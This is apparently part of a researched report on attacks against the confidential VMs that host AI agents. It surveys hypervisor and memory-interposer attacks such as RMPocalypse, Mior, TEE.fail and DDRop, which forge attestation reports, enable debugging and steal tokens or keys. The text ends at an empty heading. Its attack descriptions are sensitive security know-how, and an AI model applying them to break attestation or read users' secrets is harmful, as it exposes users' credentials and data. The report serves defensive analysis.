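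Google Cloud supplies the boot firmware for its confidential VMs and signs a list of the measurements it approves. Customers can check the signature to confirm that the firmware came from Google, but they cannot rebuild the firmware from source and get the same measurement. They therefore have to trust Google as the firmware's author, even though a confidential VM is meant to remove the need to trust Google as its operator.

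Microsoft Azure places a program called a paravisor between the hypervisor and the customer's operating system. It runs inside the TEE and handles tasks such as presenting virtual devices, which lets an existing operating system run with few changes. It also has more privileges than that operating system and can read its memory, including the mail password. Microsoft has published source code for a paravisor, OpenHCL, but a customer can't match that source to the measurement in a running VM's report. This is the same problem as TOB-WAPI-18, but in a layer that the agent's developer does not control.

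Apple could make firmware transparency a condition of moving into Google's cloud, but a small developer lacks that bargaining power. The developer could instead rent a whole physical server and install firmware it built itself, but it would then have to maintain that firmware and give up much of the convenience that makes confidential VMs attractive for agents.

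## Attacks by the host's software

Premise 1 is that someone who controls the hypervisor can't get past the hardware's access checks. If that is false, they can steal the client's mail password even when the client knows exactly what the agent's code does. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly found attacks that violate this premise on both Intel's and AMD's TEEs. The attacks in this section run as software on the host, so the attacker doesn't have to open the server or tap its memory.

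### Attacks from 2018 to 2024

A TEE shares caches and other parts of the processor with other programs, and some attacks read the data it leaves there. Foreshadow (2018) read SGX enclave memory out of a cache, including the keys that sign attestation reports, so an attacker could forge those reports. Downfall (2023) read leftover data from an internal buffer that programs on the same Intel core share.

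Other attacks make the processor malfunction. Plundervolt (2019) lowered the processor's voltage from software until an enclave made calculation errors, which could reveal its encryption keys. CacheWarp (2023) made AMD confidential VMs lose recent writes to memory and continue with old values.

ÆPIC Leak (2022) was a plain design error. Reading certain registers of Intel's interrupt controller returned leftover data, some of it from enclaves.

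The host also controls the timers that interrupt a running program. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) showed that a hypervisor can interrupt an AMD confidential VM after every instruction. This gives the attacker a detailed trace of what the program does and makes other leaks much more precise, though it does not expose the mail password directly. Intel built a countermeasure into TDX, but Wilke found a flaw that kept it from switching on, and extracted cryptographic keys from two widely used software libraries.

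In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich used interrupts to bypass authentication and gain full administrative access inside AMD and Intel confidential VMs. According to SecurityWeek, AMD said the fault was in the Linux kernel, and the researchers said Intel had reached the same conclusion.

Foreshadow, Plundervolt, ÆPIC Leak and Downfall all affected SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is dropping SGX in favour of TDX. Most agent platforms use confidential VMs rather than SGX. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 are therefore better evidence about the hardware an agent is likely to run on.

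### RMPocalypse and the table that protects itself

AMD's Reverse Map Table is too large to keep inside the processor, so it sits in ordinary memory, where its own entries keep the hypervisor from changing it. Those entries can't protect the table until it exists, so a separate, temporary barrier has to keep the hypervisor out while the security co-processor fills it in.

*RMPocalypse* (2025), by Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde of ETH Zurich, exploited a gap between the temporary barrier and the table's own protection. A single eight-byte write was enough because it changed the entry that protects the rest of the table. The attacker needed to control only the hypervisor. The attack worked every time and affected Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the three generations of AMD processors that supported SEV-SNP.

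The table also protects a page of records about each confidential VM, including its measurement and whether the host may debug it. The researchers could change both. In the mail example, the operator could start the genuine agent, let the key service check its report and send the token, and then switch on debugging and read the token from memory. The operator could also start an altered agent and give it the genuine agent's measurement. AMD's co-processor would sign a report with that false measurement, and the key service would send the token to the altered agent, so this failure of premise 1 also makes premise 2 fail.

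AMD released fixes for the flaw, CVE-2025-0033, in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). Its severity score is only 6.0 out of 10, according to SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse*. The scoring system scores attacks lower if they require high privileges. Confidential computing is supposed to stop people who have those privileges, so these scores understate how much such a flaw matters to the user of a hosted agent.

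### Four attacks on AMD's interconnect

An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network called the Infinity Fabric. The co-processor reads and writes memory over this network. Boot firmware configures part of the network at start-up because it has information about the motherboard's devices. AMD's threat model treats the boot firmware and the hypervisor as untrusted, but both can still change some of the network's settings.

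In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde used malicious boot firmware to divert the co-processor's writes while it was setting up the table. The co-processor finished without detecting this, and the table could not keep the hypervisor out. They forged attestation reports and ran a victim's VM in debug mode. The attacker must control both the boot firmware and the hypervisor, which probably rules out many individual administrators but not the company that owns the servers. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack had a 100% success rate, that it was tested on Zen 5, and that AMD had patches for Zen 3 to Zen 5.

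BreakFAST requires control of only the hypervisor. It is a confused-deputy attack, in which a program gets a more privileged one to act on its behalf. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde used the hypervisor to make the co-processor, which has the highest privileges on the chip, change protected settings. They switched off the check that keeps devices out of confidential VMs' memory, then forged reports and enabled debugging. Each exploit took 1 to 25 milliseconds and always succeeded. The researchers' summary, *BreakFAST* (2026), confirms the flaw on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor. AMD accepted that the attack fell within its threat model, issued an advisory and assigned two CVE numbers.

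Staleus exploits caching and does not divert any traffic. Processors keep recent data in caches, and the hardware normally ensures that every component gets the latest copy. Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *STALEUS*, found that the hypervisor could turn this guarantee off for the co-processor, which then worked with outdated data and could have its own writes overwritten. They falsified the page that holds a VM's measurement and debug policy. With debugging on, they inserted their own code into a fully attested VM and biased its Linux kernel's random number generator. An agent in that VM might create encryption keys that the operator can guess. AMD again accepted the report and issued an advisory, according to the researchers' summary, *Staleus* (2026).

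The researchers made Mior public in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as corrupting the routing "yet again", this time to send the co-processor's writes to a graphics card under the attacker's control. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the researchers chose a card because they believe the co-processor reads back the values it wrote to check them, and the card could return those values. The check passed, but part of the real table was never set up. The researchers then read and changed the memory of a VM whose policy forbade debugging, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one.

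Mior worked even with AMD's option to hide encrypted memory from the host turned on, the setting that Meta's auditors had wanted WhatsApp's client to require. The attacker must control the hypervisor, the boot firmware and a device such as a graphics card, which AI servers usually have. For the tests, the researchers modified the boot firmware to leave the routing settings unlocked. They defend this by saying that "AMD explicitly distrusts the UEFI", the standard form of boot firmware. The defense is fair, since a client of a confidential VM isn't supposed to have to trust the boot firmware.

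### Skyfall and other attacks on running VMs

Skyfall, also published in November 2026, exploits a cache rather than the table. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google found that when a hypervisor deliberately makes a confidential VM fail to start, part of the VM's saved state remains in a cache without the usual clean-up. The hypervisor can then read it through a timing leak. The Hacker News reports that the researchers recovered register contents and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. The same key from the mail agent's VM would expose everything the agent had stored.

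To get the key, the researchers altered the VM's own kernel so that it paused when the key was in the registers. A real operator could not do this without changing the measurement, but the researchers say interrupting the VM after each instruction would work instead. Skyfall reads data but does not alter it, so it does not allow forged reports.

The Skyfall attack builds on a group of AMD flaws disclosed in July 2025. *SKYFALL* attributes the attack partly to gaps in the fixes for those flaws. AMD had dealt with leaks involving one kind of memory address, but the researchers found that another kind leaked too.

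| Attack | What the attacker controls | Chips tested | Success rate | Forged reports? | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Zen 3, Zen 4, Zen 5 | 100% | Yes | Fixes in October 2025 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Zen 5 | 100% | Yes | Patches for Zen 3 to Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | EPYC 9334 (Zen 4), EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | 100% | Yes | Advisory, two CVE numbers |
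| Staleus | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4), EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | 100% | Falsified the records that reports draw on | Advisory, one CVE number |
| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts | Yes | Firmware dated 12 August 2026, more planned for December |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | EPYC server processors | – | No | Microcode dated 12 August 2026, firmware planned for November |

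The Mior researchers consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no way to change the boot firmware on those machines.

Two more attacks from the same period exploited weaknesses outside the table. *Heracles* (2025) exploited the repeating ciphertexts of AMD's memory encryption. The hypervisor can have a VM's encrypted pages moved to new addresses, which gives it more ciphertexts to compare. *StackWarp* (2026) used an undocumented processor setting to alter a VM's stack pointer, the register that tracks where a program keeps its temporary data. An attacker who can alter this pointer can change what the program does.

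### Findings in Intel TDX

Much of the public evidence about TDX comes from reviews that Intel took part in. Google Project Zero (2023) reported 10 confirmed vulnerabilities in TDX 1.0 code that Intel had not yet released. Microsoft and Intel's joint review of version 1.5 describes six more.

Google reviewed version 1.5 of TDX with Intel during 2025. The review, described in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), concentrated on features added since version 1.0. One of these is live migration, which moves a running VM from one physical machine to another so that a cloud provider can service the first without interrupting customers' work. According to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, the reviewers used manual review, purpose-built tools and off-the-shelf AI, and reported five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser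 weaknesses and suggestions.

In the worst case, a malicious host could change a confidential VM, which Intel calls a TD, from "migratable" to "debug" during migration. CRN's *Intel* quotes the researchers as saying that "the entire decrypted TD state is accessible from the host" after this change. The host could do this after the VM had passed attestation. For the mail agent's user, the outcome would be the same as with RMPocalypse, although the two flaws are technically unrelated. Intel patched all five vulnerabilities.

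Intel disclosed more TDX flaws in 2026. It published advisories on the TDX module on 10 February (Intel, 2026) and 11 August (Intel, 2026), both rated high and accompanied by firmware updates. On 10 November, it disclosed a flaw in the small program that handles migration. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and describes it as an authentication bypass, which lets an attacker pass for a trusted party. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counted more than 200 vulnerabilities in that week's Intel and AMD advisories, including critical ones in TDX software. Some of the fixes were still pending or unavailable.

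The worst finding of the 2025 review and a critical flaw a year later both came from migration. A client can avoid this risk because a TDX report shows whether the host is allowed to migrate the VM. A key service could refuse to give the mail token to any VM that allows migration. The operator would then have to stop the agent before servicing the machine, which is a small inconvenience for an agent that files invoices once each morning.

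The shorter list of attacks on TDX does not show that it is safer than SEV-SNP. Schlüter and colleagues planned to examine how both Intel and AMD check their interconnects. They dropped Intel because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD publishes documentation and some source code. Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no comparable co-processor, but BreakFAST calls it an open question whether Intel's chips have similar confused-deputy flaws.

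### How a firmware update restores trust

The operator of an ordinary server installs security updates to keep attackers out, but in this setting the operator may be the attacker and could deliberately leave an old, vulnerable version in place.

The client protects itself by setting a minimum patch level. Once AMD releases a fix with a higher version number, the client raises the minimum, and the key service stops sending the mail token to machines on the old version.

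As the repair to WhatsApp's client showed, this relies on old firmware being unable to sign with a key for a higher version. AMD ensures that by deriving the signing key from a chain of hashes. Each layer of firmware has a version number v from 0 to 255. The chain starts from a secret R built into the chip:

S(255) = R, and S(v − 1) = H(S(v))

Firmware at version v receives a key derived from S(v). Applying the hash function H three times to S(8) gives S(5), but computing S(8) from S(5) would require reversing H three times, which is practically impossible.

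The older forms of AMD's technology used one fixed key per chip. An attacker could install old firmware, steal the key and forge reports for every later version, so no update could restore trust in that chip. The chain of hashes improves on this. As demonstrated, RMPocalypse and its successors falsified a VM's measurement or debug policy but did not obtain keys for newer versions. A client that enforces the right minimum version can therefore exclude machines without the fix.

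However, the scheme depends on R staying secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it with software alone from an EPYC 7413, which belongs to Milan, the first processor family with SEV-SNP. They first ran their own code on the co-processor through a flaw that AMD had listed in 2021 without technical details. They then exploited missing write protection on the fuses, the one-time switches that store permanent values in a chip. Whoever holds R can compute every S(v) and sign a report for any version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

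An attacker needs control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, both of which an operator has. Requiring a higher minimum version doesn't help, because the attacker can falsely claim to meet it. A later update doesn't restore trust in a chip whose secret has already leaked. Until AMD offers another way to identify compromised chips, the cautious policy is to refuse all Milan processors. A client can do this because AMD's certificates identify the processor generation. Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan.

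### The months between report and fix

Researchers usually report an attack to the manufacturer first and agree on a publication date, so that a fix can be ready. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, about eight months before it became public in April 2026. For BreakFAST, the interval was 228 days, from 26 September 2025 to 12 May 2026. Schlüter and Shinde reported Staleus in September 2025 and presented it in August 2026. Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May.

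These periods overlapped, so when AMD released its fixes for RMPocalypse in October 2025, it already had the reports on Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus. A careful user could have raised her minimum version that month and believed the problem was over, while her client went on accepting machines that AMD knew were vulnerable in three other ways. She could not have learned this from an attestation report.

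Earlier publication might have been worse, because it would have described the flaw to every dishonest operator before anyone could fix it. But secrecy protects the user only from operators who have not found the flaw themselves. She can't measure the risk that her operator has found it, and that risk is greatest with the largest cloud companies, which employ people capable of this research.

Servers also remain exposed after publication. AMD lists co-processor firmware for Mior with a date of 12 August 2026, three months before the attack became public. According to The Hacker News, AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December. Customers have to get the boot firmware update from their server maker, which must first adapt and release it, and the operator then has to install it. Some servers will probably still be vulnerable in 2027, although the researchers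 have already published their paper and code.

During that time, the client has no good choice of minimum version. Honest operators who are still waiting for the update can't run the agent if the client requires the complete fix, but accepting the older version also means accepting an operator who is using the flaw. It might be sensible to stop the mail agent for a few weeks or move it to different hardware. A company whose business depends on hundreds of agents would find either much harder.

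### Isolated flaws or a weak design?

One reading of this record is that confidential computing has the same problems as every security technology. Researchers reported the flaws privately, and AMD and Intel accepted them and prepared fixes. Web browsers also have a long record of serious vulnerabilities, and people still sensibly use them for banking. On this view, premise 1 holds for any client that keeps its minimum version up to date, except while a flaw is waiting for a fix.

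The other reading is that AMD's design keeps failing in the same place. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior all corrupted the same table during the same stage of start-up. Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior all depended on the host's ability to change interconnect settings. Giersfeld and colleagues blame "multiple systemic weaknesses" and distinguish stop-gap fixes for their own attack from more principled defences. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by the ETH Zurich group, argues that the settings are spread over dozens of components and depend on one another in ways that nobody can test exhaustively. It concludes that designers need to rethink interconnects "from the ground up".

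That group has an interest in presenting its discoveries as a new class of attack. It also found all five of the attacks on the table and the co-processor. When researchers spend years on one component, most of the flaws they find will be there, so the clustering alone doesn't show that this part of the chip is more flawed than the others.

The second reading is still stronger for AMD. The attacks had different root causes, and four of the five worked every time on AMD's newest generation while staying within its threat model. The fifth, Staleus, did the same on both generations tested. The fix for Fabricked also did not stop Mior. If the underlying design were sound, more scrutiny should by now be turning up narrower and less reliable attacks. As long as untrusted software can configure the paths that the co-processor relies on, another flaw of this kind is likely.

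The first reading fits TDX better so far, since its known flaws are mostly errors in replaceable software. But outsiders have seen much less of Intel's hardware.

Even with these flaws, a confidential VM gives the user considerable protection. On a fully updated machine, an administrator who wants the user's password has to exploit a flaw that the manufacturer hasn't fixed. The protection is worth more for secrets that the user can revoke. If someone publishes a new flaw tomorrow, she can cancel her mail token the same day, but she can't take back the invoices the agent has already read.

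## Attacks with physical access to the memory

A hacker who breaks into a cloud company's systems from outside may gain control of the hypervisor and even the boot firmware. The company's staff can also open the server's case. Premise 5 is that the hardware withstands attacks by whoever has physical possession of it. Main memory is the easiest part to reach, because memory modules plug into sockets and everything the processor stores in them travels over wiring outside the processor chip.

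*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways of getting physical access to the memory. Technicians, administrators and contractors may have it through their jobs. Someone could plant a device or swap a memory module while the server is being shipped or set up. A law-enforcement agency could also compel the operator to open the machine. None of these requires the operator's management to intend harm.

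An attacker with physical access to the memory normally also needs control of the host's software. Many employees have only one of these, which gives the user some protection from them, but the company has both.

### Watching the memory and altering it

Server memory encryption produces the same ciphertext each time the same data is written to the same address, and it does not detect when old ciphertext is replayed. An attacker who places an interposer between the processor and a memory module can exploit both weaknesses.

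A passive interposer observes the traffic without decrypting it, but it lets the attacker see when a ciphertext repeats, which can be enough to recover a secret key. Software that signs a message typically works through a secret number in small pieces. For each piece, it reads one entry from a table it has prepared in memory. An attacker who can recognise the entries by their ciphertexts can tell which ones the software read, and from that work out the number. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) recovered a key by observing a single signature.

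An active interposer changes the traffic. If it prevents a write from taking effect, such as the one that records the user's order to stop, the old ciphertext stays in memory and still decrypts without error.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

BadRAM, from 2024, bypassed a TEE's access checks by making two addresses lead to the same physical memory location. The processor reads the size of each memory module from data stored on the module, and BadRAM changed this data so that a module appeared larger than it was. The access checks, including those that use AMD's Reverse Map Table, go by address, so the hypervisor could use one address to get around the protection on the other.

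The equipment for the attack cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. The attack works on both DDR4 and DDR5, the two most recent generations of server memory, according to TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed*. An attacker may not need physical access to the machine if the maker of the memory module left its stored data unlocked. heise online's *BadRAM* also lists SGX and TDX as targets but reports that the attack mainly affects AMD processors.

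AMD treated BadRAM as an ordinary vulnerability. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists it with a CVE number and a severity of 5.3 out of 10. AMD released firmware that checks at startup for the duplicate memory addresses that BadRAM creates, and the researchers confirmed that the fix works.

Members of the same team then built an interposer that passes this check by behaving normally during start-up and creating the duplicate addresses later. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, says the hardware costs less than 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack, published in September 2025 as Battering RAM, affects systems with DDR4 memory that use SGX or SEV-SNP.

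The results were worse for Intel than for AMD. All SGX enclaves on a server share one encryption key, so data from a victim's enclave can decrypt correctly in one the attacker controls. The researchers could read and change enclave memory at will, and extracted a key that SGX's attestation depends on. AMD gives each confidential VM its own key, which prevents this kind of reading, but the researchers still bypassed attestation on a fully updated SEV-SNP system.

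### WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap at about the same time. They used a DDR4 interposer that only observes memory traffic to recover the key that signs SGX reports, which would let an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. On Intel hardware, Battering RAM and WireTap both applied only to third-generation Xeon servers, and neither affected TDX.

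The WireTap researchers overcame that limit within weeks. On 28 October 2025, they disclosed TEE.fail, which does the same with DDR5 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. Confidential VMs run on servers with these processors.

Chuang and colleagues observed a server's memory for under $1,000 using second-hand equipment, and they consider the attack within the reach of computer hobbyists. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory.

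The researchers also attacked an AMD Zen 5 server with a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. The feature does not stop an attacker who observes the wiring directly. They extracted signing keys used by OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a confidential VM. They did not extract the key that signs AMD's own attestation reports, so the AMD result is narrower than the Intel one.

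The key extraction in TEE.fail is still serious for an agent platform, because servers use signing keys of this kind in TLS handshakes. The relay flaw in Cocos AI depends on extracting such a key. TEE.fail suggests that this is easier than it might have seemed, although the attacker would still have to work within the time limit of a single connection.

### Why an attestation key matters more than a password

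On an Intel server, an enclave written by Intel holds a key that belongs to the machine and that Intel has certified. The enclave uses this key to certify a second key, which another Intel enclave uses to sign attestation reports. Both enclaves keep their data in main memory, so an interposer can observe their memory traffic.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the machine's key from a fully updated server and used it to certify a signing key they had made. With the new key, they could sign an SGX or TDX report containing any measurement, on any computer, including one with no TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

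A stolen mail token gives an attacker access to one mailbox until the user cancels it. With an attestation key, a dishonest operator could run an altered agent on an ordinary server and present a report with the genuine agent's measurement. The report would pass every check by the key service, which would then send the altered agent the mail token of every user on the platform. The operator would need to open only one server to get the key, and could use a machine bought for the purpose.

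Intel could revoke a machine's certificate if it learned that someone had stolen the key. But the forged reports carry valid signatures, so a client has no obvious reason to report a problem. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a theft leaves few signs that an outsider could find.

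Protecting the attestation keys would not be enough either. Secret, a blockchain network that runs private programs in SGX enclaves, shares one master key among all its nodes. The researchers extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which decrypts the whole network's confidential data, without forging an attestation report. An agent platform would have the same weakness if all its VMs held one key to everyone's stored invoices.

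### Forged processor reports and borrowed GPU reports

Nvidia's GPUs issue their own attestation reports, but TEE.fail showed that a client cannot rely on those reports to detect a false report from the processor, even when the GPU itself has not been broken.

The GPU's report shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running approved firmware in confidential mode somewhere. The client relies on the confidential VM to check this report and send data only to that GPU, and relies on the processor's report to show which code the VM is running.

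Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report, so they didn't need a confidential VM. They then presented a valid Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. Both reports passed verification, even though the work ran with no TEE protection.

They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. One hosts programming notebooks, and the other is a front end for a language model, which is close to the mail agent's situation. The user would see valid evidence of an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU while the operator read her prompts and invoices. She could also receive false answers.

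Apple requires evidence from two vendors for the part of Private Cloud Compute that runs in Google's cloud. The second report helps if it is firmly tied to the same machine as the first. Otherwise, an attacker who has stolen one vendor's key can use the other vendor's report from a different machine.

### DDRop and the loss of integrity on DDR5

TEE.fail could observe DDR5 memory but not alter it. DDR5 also sends commands in a new format that makes Battering RAM's address manipulation impractical. In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, found another way to alter memory. Their interposer, DDRop, drops chosen writes without the processor detecting it.

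The parts for DDRop cost $159, not counting research and assembly. The device is compact and works at full speed, so it is harder to notice than earlier DDR5 interposers, which were bulky and had to slow the memory down. The attacker needs one short visit to install it and can do the rest from software. A technician could therefore install it for an administrator who never enters the building.

On TDX, the researchers used the lost writes to corrupt the secure page tables of a VM they controlled. The TDX module normally clears a new page table before use. Because those writes were lost, the table kept contents the researchers had prepared, which let their VM reach any physical address in the machine.

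The researchers used this access for two attacks. One switched a victim's VM into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and after a successful one the hypervisor could copy the VM's memory in readable form. The researchers then restored the original data, so the VM kept running and its attestation status did not change. This attack would expose the mail token and every invoice in memory.

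The other attack gave a malicious VM the measurement of a legitimate one. The TDX module then signed a report containing the false measurement, and the malicious VM passed attestation.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated reading a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, detects data written under another VM's key. But attackers can forge the measurement of their own VM in both modes, because that VM's records stay under its own key. The stronger mode therefore gives the mail agent's user limited protection. The operator could leave the genuine agent alone, start an altered one with a forged measurement, and wait for the key service to send it the token.

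DDRop also interferes with confidential VMs on SEV-SNP, but the forgery was demonstrated on TDX. The forgery requires an interposer in the machine that issues the report, whereas a key stolen with TEE.fail works on any computer.

| Attack | Memory | Platforms affected | Reported cost | Observes or alters | Demonstrated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | Mainly SEV-SNP | $10 | Alters | Bypassed SEV-SNP's protection against changes to memory |
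| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | SGX on servers, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Alters | Read and changed enclave memory, extracted an SGX attestation key, bypassed SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | SGX on servers | About the same as TEE.fail | Observes | Extracted the key that signs SGX reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | SGX on servers, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Observes | Extracted an Intel attestation key, and OpenSSL signing keys from an AMD confidential VM |
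| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | SGX on servers, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | Alters | Read a TDX VM's memory and forged a TDX measurement |

The costs cover only materials. Each attack also took specialists a long time to develop, but the designs for Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop are public, so anyone repeating those attacks can skip most of the development work.

### The dispute over scope

AMD declined to fix either of the 2025 attacks that affected its processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to Battering RAM, places the attack outside the published threat model for SEV-SNP. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also excludes TEE.fail, because "physical vector attacks are out of scope". Intel wrote that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement, which also puts such attacks out of scope. It issued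 no CVE for TEE.fail, so a company that tracks risks by CVE number could easily have missed it.

Both companies had published exclusions of this kind before the attacks, so a customer who read their documents closely would have known.

The researchers reply that the industry markets the technology differently. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) summarise the sales pitch in the slides for their *BadRAM* talk as "TEEs lock out the cloud provider". Similarly, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it, and can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its customer computes. A cloud provider has physical access to its own servers, so a threat model that excludes physical access leaves out much of what the provider can do.

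Ars Technica's article on the three attacks of autumn 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, found that none of the chip makers made these exclusions prominent. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all recommend their TEEs for servers at the edge of a network, which are often in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. The article also describes assurances about TEEs from more than a dozen other organisations as confusing, misleading or false. It quotes Moore, a security specialist with more than thirty years' experience, who was surprised that Intel and AMD would say physical access is "somehow out of scope when it's the entire point".

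Moore's claim is slightly too strong, because a TEE that stops only software attacks still keeps out remote administrators and anyone who has stolen their passwords. Those people probably outnumber the ones who can open a server. Attackers must also install an interposer on each machine, so interposers are a poor way to read the memory of thousands of servers, although stealing one attestation key avoids that work.

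But Chuang and colleagues identify a contradiction that the vendors' replies don't resolve. Server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. For the mail agent, this means that Intel and AMD do not guarantee premise 5 against interposers. If the user relies on that premise, she is trusting the operator not to physically tamper with the machine.

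### What an update can repair

The fix for BadRAM worked because the false information was present at start-up, when firmware could test for it. Battering RAM changes its behaviour after that test. Its researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can patch the vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek.

In reply to Battering RAM, Intel pointed to a feature of some Xeon processors that encrypts memory with several keys instead of one. Separate keys would stop an attacker's enclave from decrypting a victim's data. However, TEE.fail and DDRop both broke TDX, which already gives every confidential VM its own key.

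Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said it can't change the memory encryption in its current processors through a microcode update. Raising the minimum patch level, the usual remedy for a flaw, therefore doesn't help. The server from which they extracted the attestation key had every update and was in good standing with Intel.

Software inside the TEE can help protect against passive observation, for example by combining each sensitive value with a fresh random number before storing it, so that the ciphertexts no longer repeat. TEE.fail recommends such software countermeasures but expects them to add substantial overhead. They suit a small program such as Intel's signing enclave better than a whole virtual machine with an operating system, a mail client and hundreds of libraries. They do not protect against DDRop, which works without reading any ciphertext.

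### What new hardware would have to do

The first generation of SGX resisted these attacks because it encrypted data differently on every write and used a tree of counters to detect old data put back into memory. Dropping both protections let Intel increase the supported encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

A designer could bring back only the encryption that changes with each write, by storing a counter beside each line of memory and using it in the encryption. An 8-byte counter for every 64-byte line would take up 128 gigabytes per terabyte of data, though more compact counters would need less. The counters would defeat WireTap and TEE.fail, but they wouldn't stop replay, because an attacker could restore an old line together with its old counter. Stopping replay requires the full tree or some other way to know which data is current.

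*SecDDR* (2022), a proposed memory design, avoids the tree and its extra memory reads by protecting the connection to the memory module instead. The processor and the module agree on a secret key each time the machine starts, and both count the messages that pass between them. They use the count when encrypting each message's checksum. If someone drops or replays a message, the two counts should no longer match and the next check fails. Nvidia already protects the link between the confidential VM and the GPU in a similar way.

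This design would require new memory modules, each with its own encryption circuits, a permanent secret key and a certificate from the manufacturer or a third party, so that the processor could recognise a genuine module. Data centres would have to buy these modules as well as new processors. Memory manufacturers would also become part of the trust base, since a leaked module key could let an attacker imitate a genuine module. An observer could still see when the processor reads and writes.

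Another option, mentioned by De Meulemeester and Wilke's team, is to put the memory in the same package as the processor. An attacker would then have no socket for an interposer and would have to open the package. GPUs already have their memory there. But a server that hosts many confidential VMs may need a terabyte or more of memory, and its owner could no longer add or replace modules.

Neither Intel nor AMD appears close to restoring freshness on servers. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) notes that Intel discontinued the version of SGX with the stronger encryption partly because of its performance, and considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. In November, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is adding tamper protection to some chips. This protection is apparently built into the silicon of AMD's Versal line of programmable chips,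 and would not protect the wiring between a server's processor and its memory. Even if a better design went on sale tomorrow, servers already in use would keep their current encryption until their owners replaced them.

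## Who holds the machine, and how a client could know

An attestation report does not show where a server is. Flashbots, which develops blockchain software and runs several services in confidential VMs, points out in *Mind the Gap* that a report from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from a garage. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against an interposer, so premise 5 depends on who can reach the memory of the mail agent's server, and the client needs some way to find that out.

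Custody means physical control of the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes it from isolation, which keeps the host's software out of the TEE, and from measurement, which identifies the code inside. Isolation and measurement can both work as designed while the server's holder fits an interposer. A custody endorsement is a signed or witnessed statement of who physically holds a particular processor. Ideally it would also show that the holder protects the machine from tampering, but a company can truthfully state that it holds a server without securing the room where it is kept.

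Even a bare statement of who holds the machine helps against stolen attestation keys. An attacker could use TEE.fail to extract a key from a second-hand server and sign reports for any code. Those reports would still come with Intel's certificate for that one server, so a client that accepts only a particular cloud's servers would reject them. The attacker would have to steal a key from one of that cloud's machines. The same check stops an attacker from diverting the client to a genuine TEE in the attacker's own workshop.

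### Amazon, Microsoft and Google

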